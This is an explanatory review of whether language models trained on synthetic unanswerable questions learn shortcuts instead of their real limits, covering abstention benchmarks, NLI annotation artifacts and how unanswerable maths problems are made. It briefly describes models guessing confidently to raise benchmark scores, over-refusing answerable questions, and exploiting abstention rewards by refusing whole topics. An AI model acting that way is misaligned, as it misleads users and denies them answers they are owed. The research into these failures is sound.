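# Whether models trained on synthetic unanswerable questions learn shortcuts instead of epistemic limits

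## What is the difference between learning a shortcut and learning one's limits?

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, will answer almost any question, including questions that have no answer. A model abstains when it declines to give a definite answer, for instance by replying "I don't know", asking for a missing detail or pointing out a mistake in the question. Developers want models to abstain when an answer would be a guess. One common way to teach this is to alter ordinary questions so that they can't be answered, then train the model to abstain on them. Models trained this way do abstain more often on questions altered in the same way. It is less clear whether they have learned to recognise when a question can't be answered, or only to recognise questions that have been altered in that way.

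Models need this training partly because benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare models, reward guessing. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three popular chatbots what "PGGB" stands for and got three different wrong expansions. Most benchmarks give a point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else, so a guess can only help. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly everything and got more than three quarters of it wrong. It still scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which abstained often and made far fewer errors. Kalai and colleagues propose giving credit for abstaining. If a correct answer earns 1 point, an error 0 and an abstention *t*, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds *t*.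 They argue that better search and bigger models will not eliminate the problem, because some real questions will stay unanswerable.

Recent models still answer when they should not. *Jev in Medicine* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol got 94.6% of the answerable questions right on a medical multiple-choice test, but chose "I don't know or cannot answer" for only 8.6% of the questions where that was the correct option. Nobody had told the model that the test included such questions. This probably matters a lot, because the older GPT-4o went from 3.7% to between 44% and 52% on the same measure once the prompt included a warning. Such a large increase from a few lines of instruction suggests that a low refusal rate does not always mean a model cannot detect the problem.

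### What makes a question unanswerable

A question is unanswerable when the information or knowledge available justifies no definite answer. The reason no answer can be had is its ground of unanswerability. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, a collection of 20 datasets for testing abstention, sort the grounds into six overlapping groups, and other researchers cut them differently. The main ones are these:

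- The question leaves out a detail. "My dog was prescribed 5mg/kg Prednisone, how much should I give her?" has no answer without the dog's weight.
- A passage supplied with the question leaves it out. *RefusalBench* (2025) gives the case of a text that never names the chief executive.
- The question rests on a false premise. Asai and Choi (2020), in *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA*, found the Google query "what harry potter movie came out in 2008". None did, because the sixth film slipped to 2009.
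- Nobody knows the answer, as with the name of the first person to light a fire.
- The rules of the subject exclude an answer. *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026) uses division by zero, among other cases.
- The wording or the evidence supports more than one answer: a "bat" may be an animal or a piece of sports gear, and a report may give two different figures for the same revenue.
- The answer depends on who is replying, as in "Do you like to go to the mountains?"
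- The answer may have changed since the model's training ended, as with the current leader of a football league.

The right response depends on why the question can't be answered as it stands. The right response to the dog's owner is to ask for the dog's weight, after which the dose is simple arithmetic. No further detail will identify the first person to light a fire. When a question rests on a false premise, Yu, Min and colleagues (2022) argue in *CREPE* that it still has a good reply, which is to correct the premise.

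A synthetic unanswerable question is one that a program, a language model or a paid writer made unanswerable on purpose. *Know What You Don't Know* (2018) describes how paid writers did this for SQuAD 2.0, a widely used reading-comprehension dataset. They wrote an unanswerable question about a paragraph, then highlighted a phrase in the paragraph that could pass for the answer. Programs can make questions unanswerable more cheaply. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) describes the RefuNQ test, which replaces random nouns with concepts that do not exist. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) uses SUM, a set of competition maths problems made unanswerable by one of five kinds of edit, such as deleting a key fact or the question itself.

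A naturally unanswerable question comes from someone who wanted to know the answer. Yu and colleagues collected posts from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, and found a false presupposition in about a quarter of them. A typical example is "How exactly is current stored in power plants?" Power plants do not store current, but the person asking evidently thought they did. Yu and colleagues annotated real posts because they expected hand-written examples to differ significantly from them. *I Could've Asked That* (2024) makes the same distinction between SQuAD 2.0 and collections of search queries or chatbot conversations.

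Even when a question is natural, its "unanswerable" label can depend on how the dataset was built. In Natural Questions, a collection of Google queries, annotators looked for each answer on a single Wikipedia page, and half of the training questions count as unanswerable. Some of those have answers elsewhere. Asai and Choi give the example of a query about the DVD release of a television series, where the date existed but was not on the page.

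### Three things a model could learn

*Beyond "I Don't Know"* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates missing information with a maths problem. Marissa makes three quarters as many pounds of chocolate in one hour as Ruiz makes in two. How much do they make together if both work for twelve hours? If Ruiz makes *r* pounds in two hours, he makes 6*r* in twelve, and Marissa makes 12 × 0.75*r* = 9*r*. The total is 15*r*, but the problem doesn't include enough information to find *r*.

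Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse this problem and thousands like it. The model might learn to detect signs of how the problems were made. Deleting a sentence leaves a shorter text with fewer numbers and perhaps an abrupt join, and the model could refuse whenever those features appear. Researchers call such a pattern an annotation artifact, meaning a feature of the text that results from how the dataset was made and gives away the label. A model that relies on it has learned a shortcut, a decision rule that works on the training questions because of a cue unrelated to the task and fails where the cue is absent.

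The model might instead learn to recognize when a question leaves out a quantity that the answer depends on. This is a real property of the question, which anyone can check and which doesn't depend on the reader's ability.

Or the model might learn that it cannot itself produce the answer. The chocolate problem is poorly suited to teaching this, since nobody can solve it. Ren and colleagues offer a better example, an olympiad problem about placing 2,500 kings on a 100 × 100 chessboard, for which the number of arrangements is exactly 2. A model that cannot derive this should say so, and a stronger model should answer. Ren and colleagues call the chocolate case "data uncertainty" and the chessboard case "model uncertainty", and they point out that existing benchmarks give a question the same label regardless of which model is being tested.

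Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) make the distinction more exact in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*. They study classifiers that predict whether a model will answer a question correctly from its internal state after reading the question. That state, they argue, mixes two kinds of information. The question side, *s*<sub>Q</sub>, is information that different models could share, such as the question's topic or whether it is multiple choice. The model side, *s*<sub>M</sub>, is specific to the model, especially whether it has the required knowledge. A prediction shows question-awareness if it draws on *s*<sub>Q</sub>, but self-awareness only if it draws on *s*<sub>M</sub>. By self-awareness they mean knowing what one knows, and they make no claim about consciousness.

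By this standard, some well-known tests measure the wrong thing. The 2023 dataset SelfAware contains the question about liking the mountains and labels it unanswerable. That label is the same for a small model, a large model or a person, so it cannot depend on what the respondent knows. Seo and colleagues say that sorting such questions takes reading comprehension.

If a model is good at science and bad at history, a classifier that predicts an error on every history question will do fairly well. Seo and colleagues count this as a shortcut, because a self-aware model, like a person, should recognise the particular things it does know within an unfamiliar field. That may seem too strict, since "I am bad at history" is arguably a piece of self-knowledge. But it seems right for the purpose, because a model that refused all history questions would also refuse the ones it can answer.

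Question-awareness in Seo and colleagues' sense covers both the abrupt join and the missing quantity, since both are in the text for any model to use. Abstention training needs to separate the two, because only finding missing quantities is useful. A veterinary assistant that notices that the dog's weight is missing has done all the owner needs, without self-knowledge in their sense. The PGGB question, however, may well have an answer that the model lacks, and only a model that can detect that gap can tell that it needs to look the answer up.

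A model can be good at spotting flawed questions and still be bad at admitting gaps in its own knowledge. Ren and colleagues asked 18 models to state which kind of uncertainty applied, and scored them with F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that combines the share of cases caught with the share of flags that were correct. On knowledge questions, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, scored 69.8 for spotting flawed questions and 4.0 for admitting its own gaps. Gemini 3 Flash scored 72.0 and 29.0, though on maths problems it did better at admitting its own failures. The higher scores on knowledge questions may be inflated, because the flawed questions all came from SelfAware and the sound ones from two other datasets, so a model could have told some of them apart by style. Models also mistook their own ignorance for a flaw in the question. When asked which joke an editor removed from Wikipedia's page on dragons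 on a certain leap day, models that did not know tended to call the question "vague", although it was specific.

Training can also start from a model's own failures. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave a model full reward for solving a maths problem, none for a wrong answer and partial reward for abstaining, with no labels marking which problems were too hard. On problems from AIME, a difficult American school competition, the most cautious setting cut wrong answers from 79.1% to 8.9% and lowered correct ones by 3.1 percentage points. Because the reward depends on what this particular model can do, this method comes closest of these to teaching a model a fact about itself. But the model could still learn a rule about the questions instead. If it fails most geometry problems, abstaining on all geometry would earn it a good part of the same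 reward.

### A worked example: refusing on a cue word

This example and its numbers are invented. A developer makes maths problems unanswerable with a program that usually replaces a number with the word "several", as in "A baker fills several trays with 12 rolls each. How many rolls are there?" The word appears in 90% of the synthetic unanswerable questions and in 5% of the answerable ones, where it doesn't affect the answer ("After several days of rain, Ana bought 3 umbrellas at $8 each"). The trained model learns to refuse when "several" occurs and to answer otherwise. Among questions that people really ask, the word occurs in 10% of the unanswerable ones and 10% of the answerable ones.

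For example, a model might refuse 900 of 1,000 unanswerable synthetic questions, a refusal rate of 90%, and 50 of 1,000 answerable ones, a false refusal rate of 5%. About 95% of its refusals would then be correct. On natural questions, the same model might refuse 100 of 1,000 unanswerable questions and 100 of 1,000 answerable ones.

| Test questions | Refusal rate | False refusal rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
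| Synthetic | 90% | 5% | 0.925 |
| Natural | 10% | 10% | 0.5 |

AUROC combines the two rates into one number. It is the probability that a random unanswerable question gets a higher score for "unanswerable" from the model than a random answerable one, with a tie counting as half. Perfect separation would give 1.0. Here the score is 1 if the cue is present and 0 otherwise. On the synthetic set, the unanswerable question scores higher with probability 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855. The two tie with probability 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.14, which adds 0.07 and gives an AUROC of 0.925. On the natural set, the same calculation gives 0.09 + 0.41 = 0.5, the same as random guessing.

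Reporting only the refusal rate can hide this. If "several" were more common in natural questions, appearing in 40% of both answerable and unanswerable ones, the refusal rate would rise from 10% to 40%, which would look like a fourfold improvement. But the false refusal rate would rise just as much, and the AUROC would still be 0.5.

A refusal also gives the user no information about whether a question is answerable. Suppose a quarter of natural questions are unanswerable, roughly the share of Reddit questions that Yu and colleagues found to contain false presuppositions. Out of 1,000 questions, the original model refuses 25 of the 250 unanswerable ones and 75 of the 750 answerable ones. A quarter of its refusals are justified, the same share expected if it refused questions at random. It chooses correctly between answering and refusing 700 times, while a model that never refused would do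 so 750 times.

A second model that did check for missing quantities, but made occasional mistakes, could score the same 90% and 5% on the synthetic set. Testing on held-out synthetic questions would not distinguish the two models, because the cue appears in those questions as often as in the training ones.

There is some reason to expect models to learn the shortcut. In *Why Machine Reading Comprehension Models Learn Shortcuts?*, Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2021) built pairs of reading questions that differed in whether a shortcut would work, such as a "when" question about a passage with only one date in it. BERT, an early language model, reached an F1 of 90% on the shortcut versions after 250 training steps, but needed 350 on versions that required recognising a paraphrase. With another early model, raising the share of shortcut questions in training from none to 90% lowered the score on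 the harder questions from 69% to 55%. Both models are tiny by today's standards, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over. The incentive still applies, because once a simple rule earns nearly all the reward, there is little pressure to learn a harder one.

Real questions, unlike those in the invented example, contain cues to whether they can be answered. Asai and Choi trained a classifier that saw only the question, without the document meant to answer it. It sorted Google queries into answerable and unanswerable with 72.7% accuracy, against 58.9% for always giving the more common label. Some of its successes came from phrases such as "which of the following" in queries where the list itself was missing. That phrase is a cue, but it also points to a real defect, since without the list there is nothing to choose from. A classifier that reacts to the phrase without checking for the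 list will be right about these queries but wrong about queries that include the list.

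## What did hypothesis-only baselines reveal about natural language inference?

Asai and Choi's classifier, which got the question without the document, is a partial-input baseline, meaning a classifier that receives too little of the input to solve the task properly. If it does well anyway, the part it receives must contain clues to the label. Researchers worked out the uses and limits of this check mostly on natural language inference. In that task, a system reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis (makes it true), contradicts it (makes it false) or leaves it open, which researchers call "neutral". The premise "Two women are hiking in the wilderness" entails that there are two women outdoors. It contradicts the claim that they are in a living room, and it leaves open whether they are sisters.

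In natural language inference, the label describes how a hypothesis relates to its premise. "There are two women outdoors" would be a contradiction if the women in the premise had been in a living room, so the hypothesis alone should not determine the label. A classifier that sees only the hypothesis *h* does best by picking the label *l* with the highest probability *p*(*l* | *h*), and its accuracy is then the average of that highest probability over all hypotheses. If hypotheses look alike whatever their label, *p*(*l* | *h*) is just *p*(*l*), the overall share of each label, and the classifier can do no better than always choosing the most common label. If a hypothesis-only baseline reliably scores higher than that, the wording of the hypotheses carries information about the label.

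### Cues that human writers left

The Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), from 2015, contains more than half a million sentence pairs. Paid online workers read a photo caption and wrote three sentences: one definitely true given the caption, one that might be true and one definitely not true. MultiNLI, a successor, used the same method with more varied premises, including fiction, letters and telephone conversations. Both datasets therefore have nearly equal shares of the three labels.

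In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues trained fastText on the hypotheses alone. This simple classifier, which uses only single words and adjacent word pairs, labelled 67.0% of SNLI's test items correctly. Always choosing the most common label would have scored 34.3%. On MultiNLI's two test sets, fastText scored 53.9% and 52.3%, compared with 35.4% and 35.2% for the most common label.

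The words that predicted the labels suggest habits of people who had to write many sentences quickly. To write something true, workers made the caption vaguer, changing a dog to an "animal", a guitar to an "instrument", and an exact number to "some" or "at least". To write something that might be true, they added a detail or a motive, so "tall", "sad", "favorite" and "because" signal a neutral pair. To write something false, they used "nobody" or "no", or said the people in the picture were sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. "Cat" signals contradiction, probably because so many of the photos showed dogs. Length also helped predict the label, since half of the hypotheses with twelve or more words were neutral and a similar share of those with five or fewer were entailed.

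Some of these habits may have come from the workers' instructions, which gave one example, about two dogs running through a field, with the answers "There are animals outdoors", "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" and "The pets are sitting on a couch". In the resulting data, "animal" and "outdoors" were among the words most strongly associated with entailment, and clauses of purpose like "to catch a stick" were associated with neutral pairs.

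The classifier did well by combining many weak cues. None of the five words most strongly associated with contradiction in SNLI appears in more than 3.2% of the contradictory hypotheses. This makes the problem hard to notice when checking examples one at a time.

Gururangan and colleagues then split the test items into easy ones, which fastText got right without the premise, and hard ones, which it got wrong. DIIN, one of the best models of the time, was given both sentences and scored 93.4% on SNLI's easy items and 72.7% on the hard ones. Gururangan and colleagues concluded that such models "rely heavily on annotation artifacts". The gap suggests some reliance, but a model that used only fastText's cues would have got every hard item wrong, and DIIN got nearly three quarters of them right. The gap has also narrowed with better models. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020) report in *HypoNLI*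 that RoBERTa scored 82.7% on the same hard items and 91.7% overall.

Some hard items may be hard because their labels are wrong. Liu and colleagues built a stricter hard set, in which every telltale phrase points to the wrong label, and illustrate it with a premise about a bare-chested man putting his head through a toilet seat. The hypothesis that he has "no chest hair" is labeled as entailed. The word "no" usually signals contradiction, so the item is hard by their definition. But a bare-chested man can have chest hair, so a careful reader might reject the label too.

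Gururangan and colleagues warn that deleting the easy items to fix this can create new cues. If a developer removes every contradiction containing "no", the word then appears mostly in neutral and entailed pairs, and a classifier can learn that "no" means the premise does not contradict the hypothesis. They suggest balancing cues across the labels instead.

The problem was not confined to sentences that people wrote to order. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, trained a neural network on the hypotheses of ten datasets. It beat the commonest label on six of them:

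| Dataset | Source of the hypotheses | Hypothesis-only accuracy | Commonest label |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Paid workers | 69.0% | 34.3% |
| MultiNLI | Paid workers | 55.5% | 35.5% |
| SPR | A program filling in templates | 86.6% | 65.4% |
| SciTail | Science questions joined to candidate answers | 66.6% | 60.0% |
| JOCI | Automatic text generators | 62.6% | 57.3% |
| FN+ | A program swapping single words | 61.1% | 57.5% |

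FN+ is the most instructive of these for questions that a program has made unanswerable. Its hypotheses are copies of the premise with one word replaced, and the bad replacements often broke the grammar, as in "That is the way the system creations". In samples of the baseline's predictions, Poliak and colleagues found that 88% of the hypotheses it correctly called entailed were grammatical, compared with only 20% of those it correctly called not entailed. Grammar didn't fully account for the predictions, since most of the hypotheses it wrongly called entailed were also ungrammatical. But the baseline's gains came almost entirely from pairs that were not entailed, as one would expect if broken grammar gave away some labels.

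### Cues that language models leave

Developers now often use language models to write training data, including unanswerable questions. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) tested whether this removes the cues. They gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B nearly the same instructions that SNLI's workers had received, along with a third of SNLI's training premises and all the premises of an evaluation set. Each model produced 133,629 training pairs. They excluded a fourth model, PaLM 2, because they disagreed with too many of its labels.

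They then trained two hypothesis-only classifiers on each dataset, BERT and a Naive Bayes model that uses only single words. Both were more accurate on the machine-written data than on SNLI. The table gives BERT's accuracies from an earlier version of the study, Proebsting and Poliak's *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024). Guessing would score about 0.33.

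| Tested on hypotheses from | Trained on SNLI | Trained on Llama 2 | Trained on Mistral | Trained on GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.65 |
| Llama 2 | 0.70 | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Mistral | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.96 |

Most surprisingly, the SNLI-trained classifier scored higher on GPT-4's hypotheses (0.88) than on new ones by humans (0.72), even though it had learned only the habits of SNLI's human writers. With Naive Bayes, the scores were 0.82 and 0.64. GPT-4's hypotheses seem to contain the same patterns as the paid workers', but more consistently.

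GPT-4 most often contradicted a caption by putting people in a swimming pool. The phrase "swimming in a pool" occurs more than 10,000 times in the training set it wrote, and the word "swimming" more than 16,000 times, 92% of them in contradictions. GPT-4 wrote about 44,500 contradictions, so roughly a third of them must involve swimming. Mistral's usual phrase was "sitting on a bench". A Naive Bayes classifier using only ten well-chosen words exceeded 60% accuracy on each of the three machine-written datasets, but with ten words on SNLI it barely beat always guessing the most common label. As with the human workers, some cues came from the instructions. "Someone" and "catch", which signal neutral pairs in Llama 2's data, both appear in the prompt's example of a neutral hypothesis.

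A dataset can have accurate labels and still be very easy to solve through shortcuts, so checking the labels would not have revealed the problem. Proebsting and Poliak agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels in a sample, slightly more than the 92.7% for SNLI.

The models also seem to leave similar cues in the hypotheses they write. A classifier trained on Llama 2's hypotheses scored 0.81 on GPT-4's but only 0.58 on SNLI's, and the other two classifiers trained on machine-written hypotheses also did worst on SNLI. This may be partly because the machine-written sets are easier overall. Even so, a developer who uses one model to write the training data and another to write the test data may not get an independent test, because the same shortcut may work on both.

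Human-written datasets can share cues in the same way. In *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2019) trained hypothesis-only classifiers on SNLI and tested them on other datasets. The classifiers had an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.64 on MultiNLI but 0.51 on JOCI, which is close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. Cues learned from MultiNLI were misleading on JOCI, where the AUROC was 0.46, below chance. Good results on a second dataset are therefore reassuring only if it does not contain the same cues.

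Proebsting and Poliak tested older models (GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B) with a single prompt. The models also handled each premise separately, so they could not follow the advice given to human workers to avoid reusing a sentence. But newer models alone have not solved the problem. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) had GPT-5.5 and Llama 4 Maverick write hypotheses for recent Wikipedia sentences. When the models followed MultiNLI's instructions and examples, a hypothesis-only classifier trained on MultiNLI got 65.5% of the new items right, compared with 54.3% on MultiNLI itself. When the instructions ruled out the best-known cues, such as negation in contradictions, its accuracy on the new items fell to 41.9%. Asking for cue-free text evidently helps a lot, but the test could only detect cues that MultiNLI also contains, so the models may have replaced them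 with others.

### Why a high score does not convict the full model

A hypothesis-only baseline is a separate classifier, so its score describes the dataset. A model that reads both sentences might ignore the cues in the hypothesis because it has better evidence. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, compare such a model to a person learning a task from examples that happen to contain giveaways. The person would have to rely on the giveaways without the context, but might still learn to do the task properly with it.

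To test whether models use the premise, Srikanth and Rudinger took items whose labels a simple classifier could guess without it and rewrote the premise so that the correct label changed. One hypothesis was "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert". The original premise put the girl in a green field, which made the hypothesis false, and the new one put her on an ox in the Sahara, which made it true. A RoBERTa model trained on ordinary SNLI pairs gave the new label for 76% to 90% of the edited SNLI items in five of the six kinds of change, but for only 42% when a neutral pair became an entailed one. So the model used the premise, though apparently not enough to overcome every cue in the hypothesis.

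*Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues, 2023), a larger study, found more mixed results. It replaced the premise with a random one from the same dataset. This makes "neutral" the right answer, so a model that had predicted "entailed" or "contradicted" should change its prediction. Models trained on MultiNLI did so 47% to 82% of the time, so they often kept their predictions after the original premise was removed. Models trained on RTE, a smaller inference dataset with weaker cues, changed their predictions at least 97% of the time.

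Models trained on SQuAD 2.0, the reading-comprehension dataset with unanswerable questions, also changed their answers about 98% of the time or more when Elazar and colleagues replaced the passage with a random one. But they acknowledge that a model relying on word overlap could do nearly perfectly on this test, since a random passage is usually about a different topic and shares few words with the question. SQuAD 2.0's own unanswerable questions are harder because their writers aimed for questions that the passage almost answers.

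Today's large models can use these cues even without training on the dataset. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis removed all the nouns from both sentences, which leaves a human reader with little information. On MultiNLI, the systems that answered without first reasoning kept 36% to 72% of their above-chance accuracy. On ANLI, whose writers had to find hypotheses that fooled strong models, they kept 14% to 29%. The pattern also held on newly written items that no model could have seen, which counts against memorisation as the explanation. All eight large models kept more of their performance on items with MultiNLI's cues than on items without them, and removing function words such as "no" reversed this advantage. These results show that the models fall back on cues when the nouns are missing, but they are weaker evidence about how the models handle complete sentences.

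Training on the data may matter more than the cues themselves. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, studied a task whose examples, like those in abstention training, are made by deliberately spoiling good ones. Benchmark makers inserted an error into the log of an AI agent, a model that carries out a task in many steps, and a second model had to find the faulty step. In one set of 311 logs, the insertion also caused the agent's written reasoning to stop after the error, so picking the last step with reasoning would give the right answer 99.7% of the time, regardless of what the log said.

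GPT-4.1, which was not trained on these logs, found 58.8% of the errors and did not seem to use this cue. Small models that Xu and Gao trained on the logs found 99.7% to 100%. When Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning after the error, so that the reasoning no longer stopped there, the trained models lost between 31 and 99 percentage points, with the smaller model losing nearly everything. Untrained models lost at most 9. Much of what the trained models had learned was a side effect of how the errors had been inserted.

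Another of their tests compared inserted errors with mistakes that agents had made on their own. A classifier that saw only the words of the current step located 65.7% of the inserted errors and 20.0% of the natural ones. GPT-4.1 located 48.1% of the inserted errors and 54.5% of the natural ones. However, the inserted and natural errors mostly came from different kinds of task. Within one kind of task, the classifier's gap shrank from 45.7 points to 12.5, and the remaining gap could be due to chance. The comparison is suggestive, but it doesn't separate the effect of insertion from the effect of the task.

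### Why a low score does not clear the dataset

Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, used a deliberately absurd dataset to show that a baseline can fail on data that still contain a trivial shortcut. They copied each SNLI item three times, gave each copy a different label and replaced its premise with the name of that label. Every hypothesis then occurs equally often with each label, so a hypothesis-only classifier can only guess, but a model that reads the premise can score 100% without understanding anything.

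A premise-only baseline would expose that trick, so they built a second dataset in which neither sentence gives the label away by itself. Each premise gets one of the code words A, C and E, and each hypothesis gets B, D or F:

| | Hypothesis has B | Hypothesis has D | Hypothesis has F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premise has A | Entailed | Neutral | Contradicted |
| Premise has C | Contradicted | Entailed | Neutral |
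| Premise has E | Neutral | Contradicted | Entailed |

Every row and every column contains each label once. Knowing one code word therefore says nothing about the label, and knowing both settles it.

Real data contain milder versions of this. Feng and colleagues gave BERT the hypothesis plus the last noun of the premise, which should add almost no useful information. Accuracy on SNLI rose from 70.1% to 74.6%, a 15% reduction in errors. In one newly solved example, the hypothesis was "The young boy is crying" and the added word was "camera". The model correctly chose contradiction, presumably because children facing a camera in these captions tend to be smiling. Word overlap is another cue that can only be detected using both sentences. Gururangan and colleagues found that 8.8% of SNLI's entailed hypotheses use only words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of the others.

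A hypothesis-only baseline can also miss cues because it is too weak. On four of their ten datasets, Poliak and colleagues' classifier did no better than always guessing the most common label. These were the four smallest datasets, with 10,000 pairs or fewer, so the classifier may have had too few training examples. One of the four was SICK, a set of sentence pairs that people had labelled but not written. Zhang and colleagues later tested SICK with a classifier trained on SNLI's much larger set of hypotheses. It reached an AUROC of 0.625, so SICK's hypotheses did contain usable cues that the earlier baseline had missed.

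Researchers still read too much into low scores. *SEA-NLI* (2026), an inference dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, reports that two versions of the Gemma model scored between 21% and 29% when they saw only the hypothesis. Since this is below the 33.3% expected from guessing, the paper concludes that the dataset is "robust against simple annotation artifacts". But prompting a model that wasn't trained on the dataset is a poor way to look for cues, because the model hasn't learned which words go with which label. A classifier trained on the hypotheses would be a much better test. The reported scores are also F1 scores, which fall when a model gives the same answer to everything. With three equally common labels, answering "neutral" every time would give an average F1 of about 17%.

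### How far the comparison with unanswerable questions goes

The comparison works best when a question comes with a passage. The passage corresponds to the premise and the question to the hypothesis, and whether the passage contains the answer depends on both. For example, "Who is the chief executive?" can be answered from some company reports but not others. If a classifier can tell from the questions alone which ones their passages answer, it is relying on cues in the questions, not on whether the information is missing. Such cues are likely because people or models writing unanswerable questions, like SNLI's workers, look at a text and have to write a sentence that fits a label chosen in advance.

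A question-only baseline is a poor test for shortcuts when the wording alone makes a question unanswerable. Readers can tell without a passage that "Do you like to go to the mountains?" has no single correct answer, and that a request to divide seven by zero has none. A classifier that flags these questions may be responding to the reason they are unanswerable. Poliak and colleagues found a similar case in SPR, where their hypothesis-only baseline correctly judged "Experts were sentient" to be true and "The campaign was sentient" to be false. They considered this a different kind of bias because it reflects how the world works and would be useful outside the dataset. Still, a legitimate clue can be crude, like the phrase "which of the following" in Asai and Choi's queries.

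Maths problems with a missing number fall in between. There is no separate passage to hide, so a classifier that reads the whole problem has all the evidence it needs. Researchers can still withhold word order, as some have done with abstention benchmarks. The problem about Marissa's and Ruiz's chocolate shares almost all its words with a version that states how much Ruiz makes, so a classifier that reliably told such pairs apart from word counts alone would probably be using some trace of the editing. The same accuracy on questions about personal taste might not reflect a shortcut at all. A single baseline score is therefore hard to interpret for a benchmark that mixes several grounds of unanswerability, as AbstentionBench does, and it makes more sense to report a score for each ground.

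## How are unanswerable questions made, and what traces can the making leave?

Most synthetic unanswerable questions start as answerable ones. They become unanswerable when someone changes the question or the accompanying passage, and either change can leave traces in the text.

### Editing competition problems

SUM, short for Synthetic Unanswerable Math, is a set of spoiled maths problems that several later studies have reused. To build it, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, took DeepScaleR, a collection of 40,307 problems largely from maths competitions, and prompted OpenAI's o3-mini to make the problems unanswerable. The prompt describes five kinds of edit and gives an example of each:

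| Kind of edit | Original | Edited |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a key fact | Suzanne runs a 5-kilometre race, and her parents' donation doubles with each kilometre | She runs "a race" |
| Make a key fact vague | Nadine has 20 white pebbles | She has "more than 20" |
| Add an impossible condition | A machine makes 30 cans every 30 minutes | It makes 30 cans every 0 minutes |
| Ask about something unrelated | How many marbles does Alex have? | How many does Johnson have? (The problem mentions no Johnson.) |
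| Delete the question | How old is Jennifer's sister now? | "How?" |

The prompt tells o3-mini to try solving the edited problem and to edit it again if it succeeds. It also rules out telltale words such as "unspecified", "unknown" and "missing". Because some edits would be too easy to spot, the model may choose whichever kind suits a problem, or reply "I can't". Shi and colleagues give the example of changing the time in a clock problem from 2:15 to 25:15. They also added the same sentence to every problem, telling the model answering it to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer. Adding the sentence only to the edited problems would have given them away.

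A successful edit can be very small. In one problem, a blackboard shows consecutive positive integers starting with 1. Someone erases one of them, the average of the rest is 35 7/17, and the solver must find the erased number. The average equals 602/17, so the number of integers left must be a multiple of 17. If the list starts with 1, the only count that fits is 68, so the list ran from 1 to 69 and the erased number is 7.

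The edit deletes only the words that say where the list starts. Four lists then fit:

| List | Erased number |
|---|---|
| 1 to 69 | 7 |
| 10 to 61 | 40 |
| 18 to 52 | 21 |
| 27 to 44 | 37 |

The edited problem therefore has no single answer. Shi and colleagues show a model trained on SUM correctly declining to answer it, but its stated reason, that infinitely many lists fit, is false.

### Finding out what the answer depends on

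An editor working this way has to guess which facts matter. Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, also start from DeepScaleR, but they map out a solution before changing anything. One of their examples is a contest with ten problems, where a correct answer earns 5 points and a wrong one costs 2. Olivia answered every problem and scored 29. How many did she get right? Their method has five steps:

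1. A language model splits the problem into background, conditions and question.
2. It writes out a solution as a graph, with arrows leading from the conditions through intermediate results to the answer. If Olivia got *c* problems right, she got 10 − *c* wrong. The points then give 5*c* − 2(10 − *c*) = 29, so *c* = 7.
3. It picks a condition that the solution uses and breaks it, for instance by removing a number, removing a relationship or narrowing a definition. Here it removes the two point values. It also records what is now missing.
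4. It rewrites everything as a fluent problem. The new version says that correct answers add points and incorrect ones subtract them, but not how many.
5. A filter, which is also a language model, checks that the original reasoning was sound and that the new problem can't be solved. Problems that fail either check are thrown out.

The graph prevents pointless edits, such as changing Olivia's name. It doesn't guarantee that an edit makes the problem unanswerable, because a condition used in one solution may be unnecessary in another. The filter has to catch those cases. Tong and colleagues made 120,000 training problems this way.

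### A catalogue of 176 changes

*RefusalBench* takes a more systematic approach to questions that come with passages, using 176 instructions for introducing a flaw into a question or its passage. The instructions cover six kinds of flaw, such as ambiguity, contradiction and missing information, at three levels of severity. Four language models each carry out instructions, and the benchmark includes only results that all four approve.

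In one example, the original question is "When did the East India Company take control of India?" The edit changes "the East India Company" to "the company" and adds a sentence about the Dutch East India Company to the passage. A model is now expected to refuse because "the company" could mean either company.

The mildest edits are supposed to leave the question answerable. They account for 536 of the 1,600 items in the version based on Natural Questions, so a model can't do well there just by detecting edits. In SUM and in Tong and colleagues' training data, detecting the edit is enough, because every edited problem is labeled "unanswerable".

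The instructions themselves could still become a cue. *RefusalBench* warns that a developer who used the catalogue to produce training data might get high scores by "overfitting to lever patterns" (a "lever" is an instruction).

### Wording and grammar

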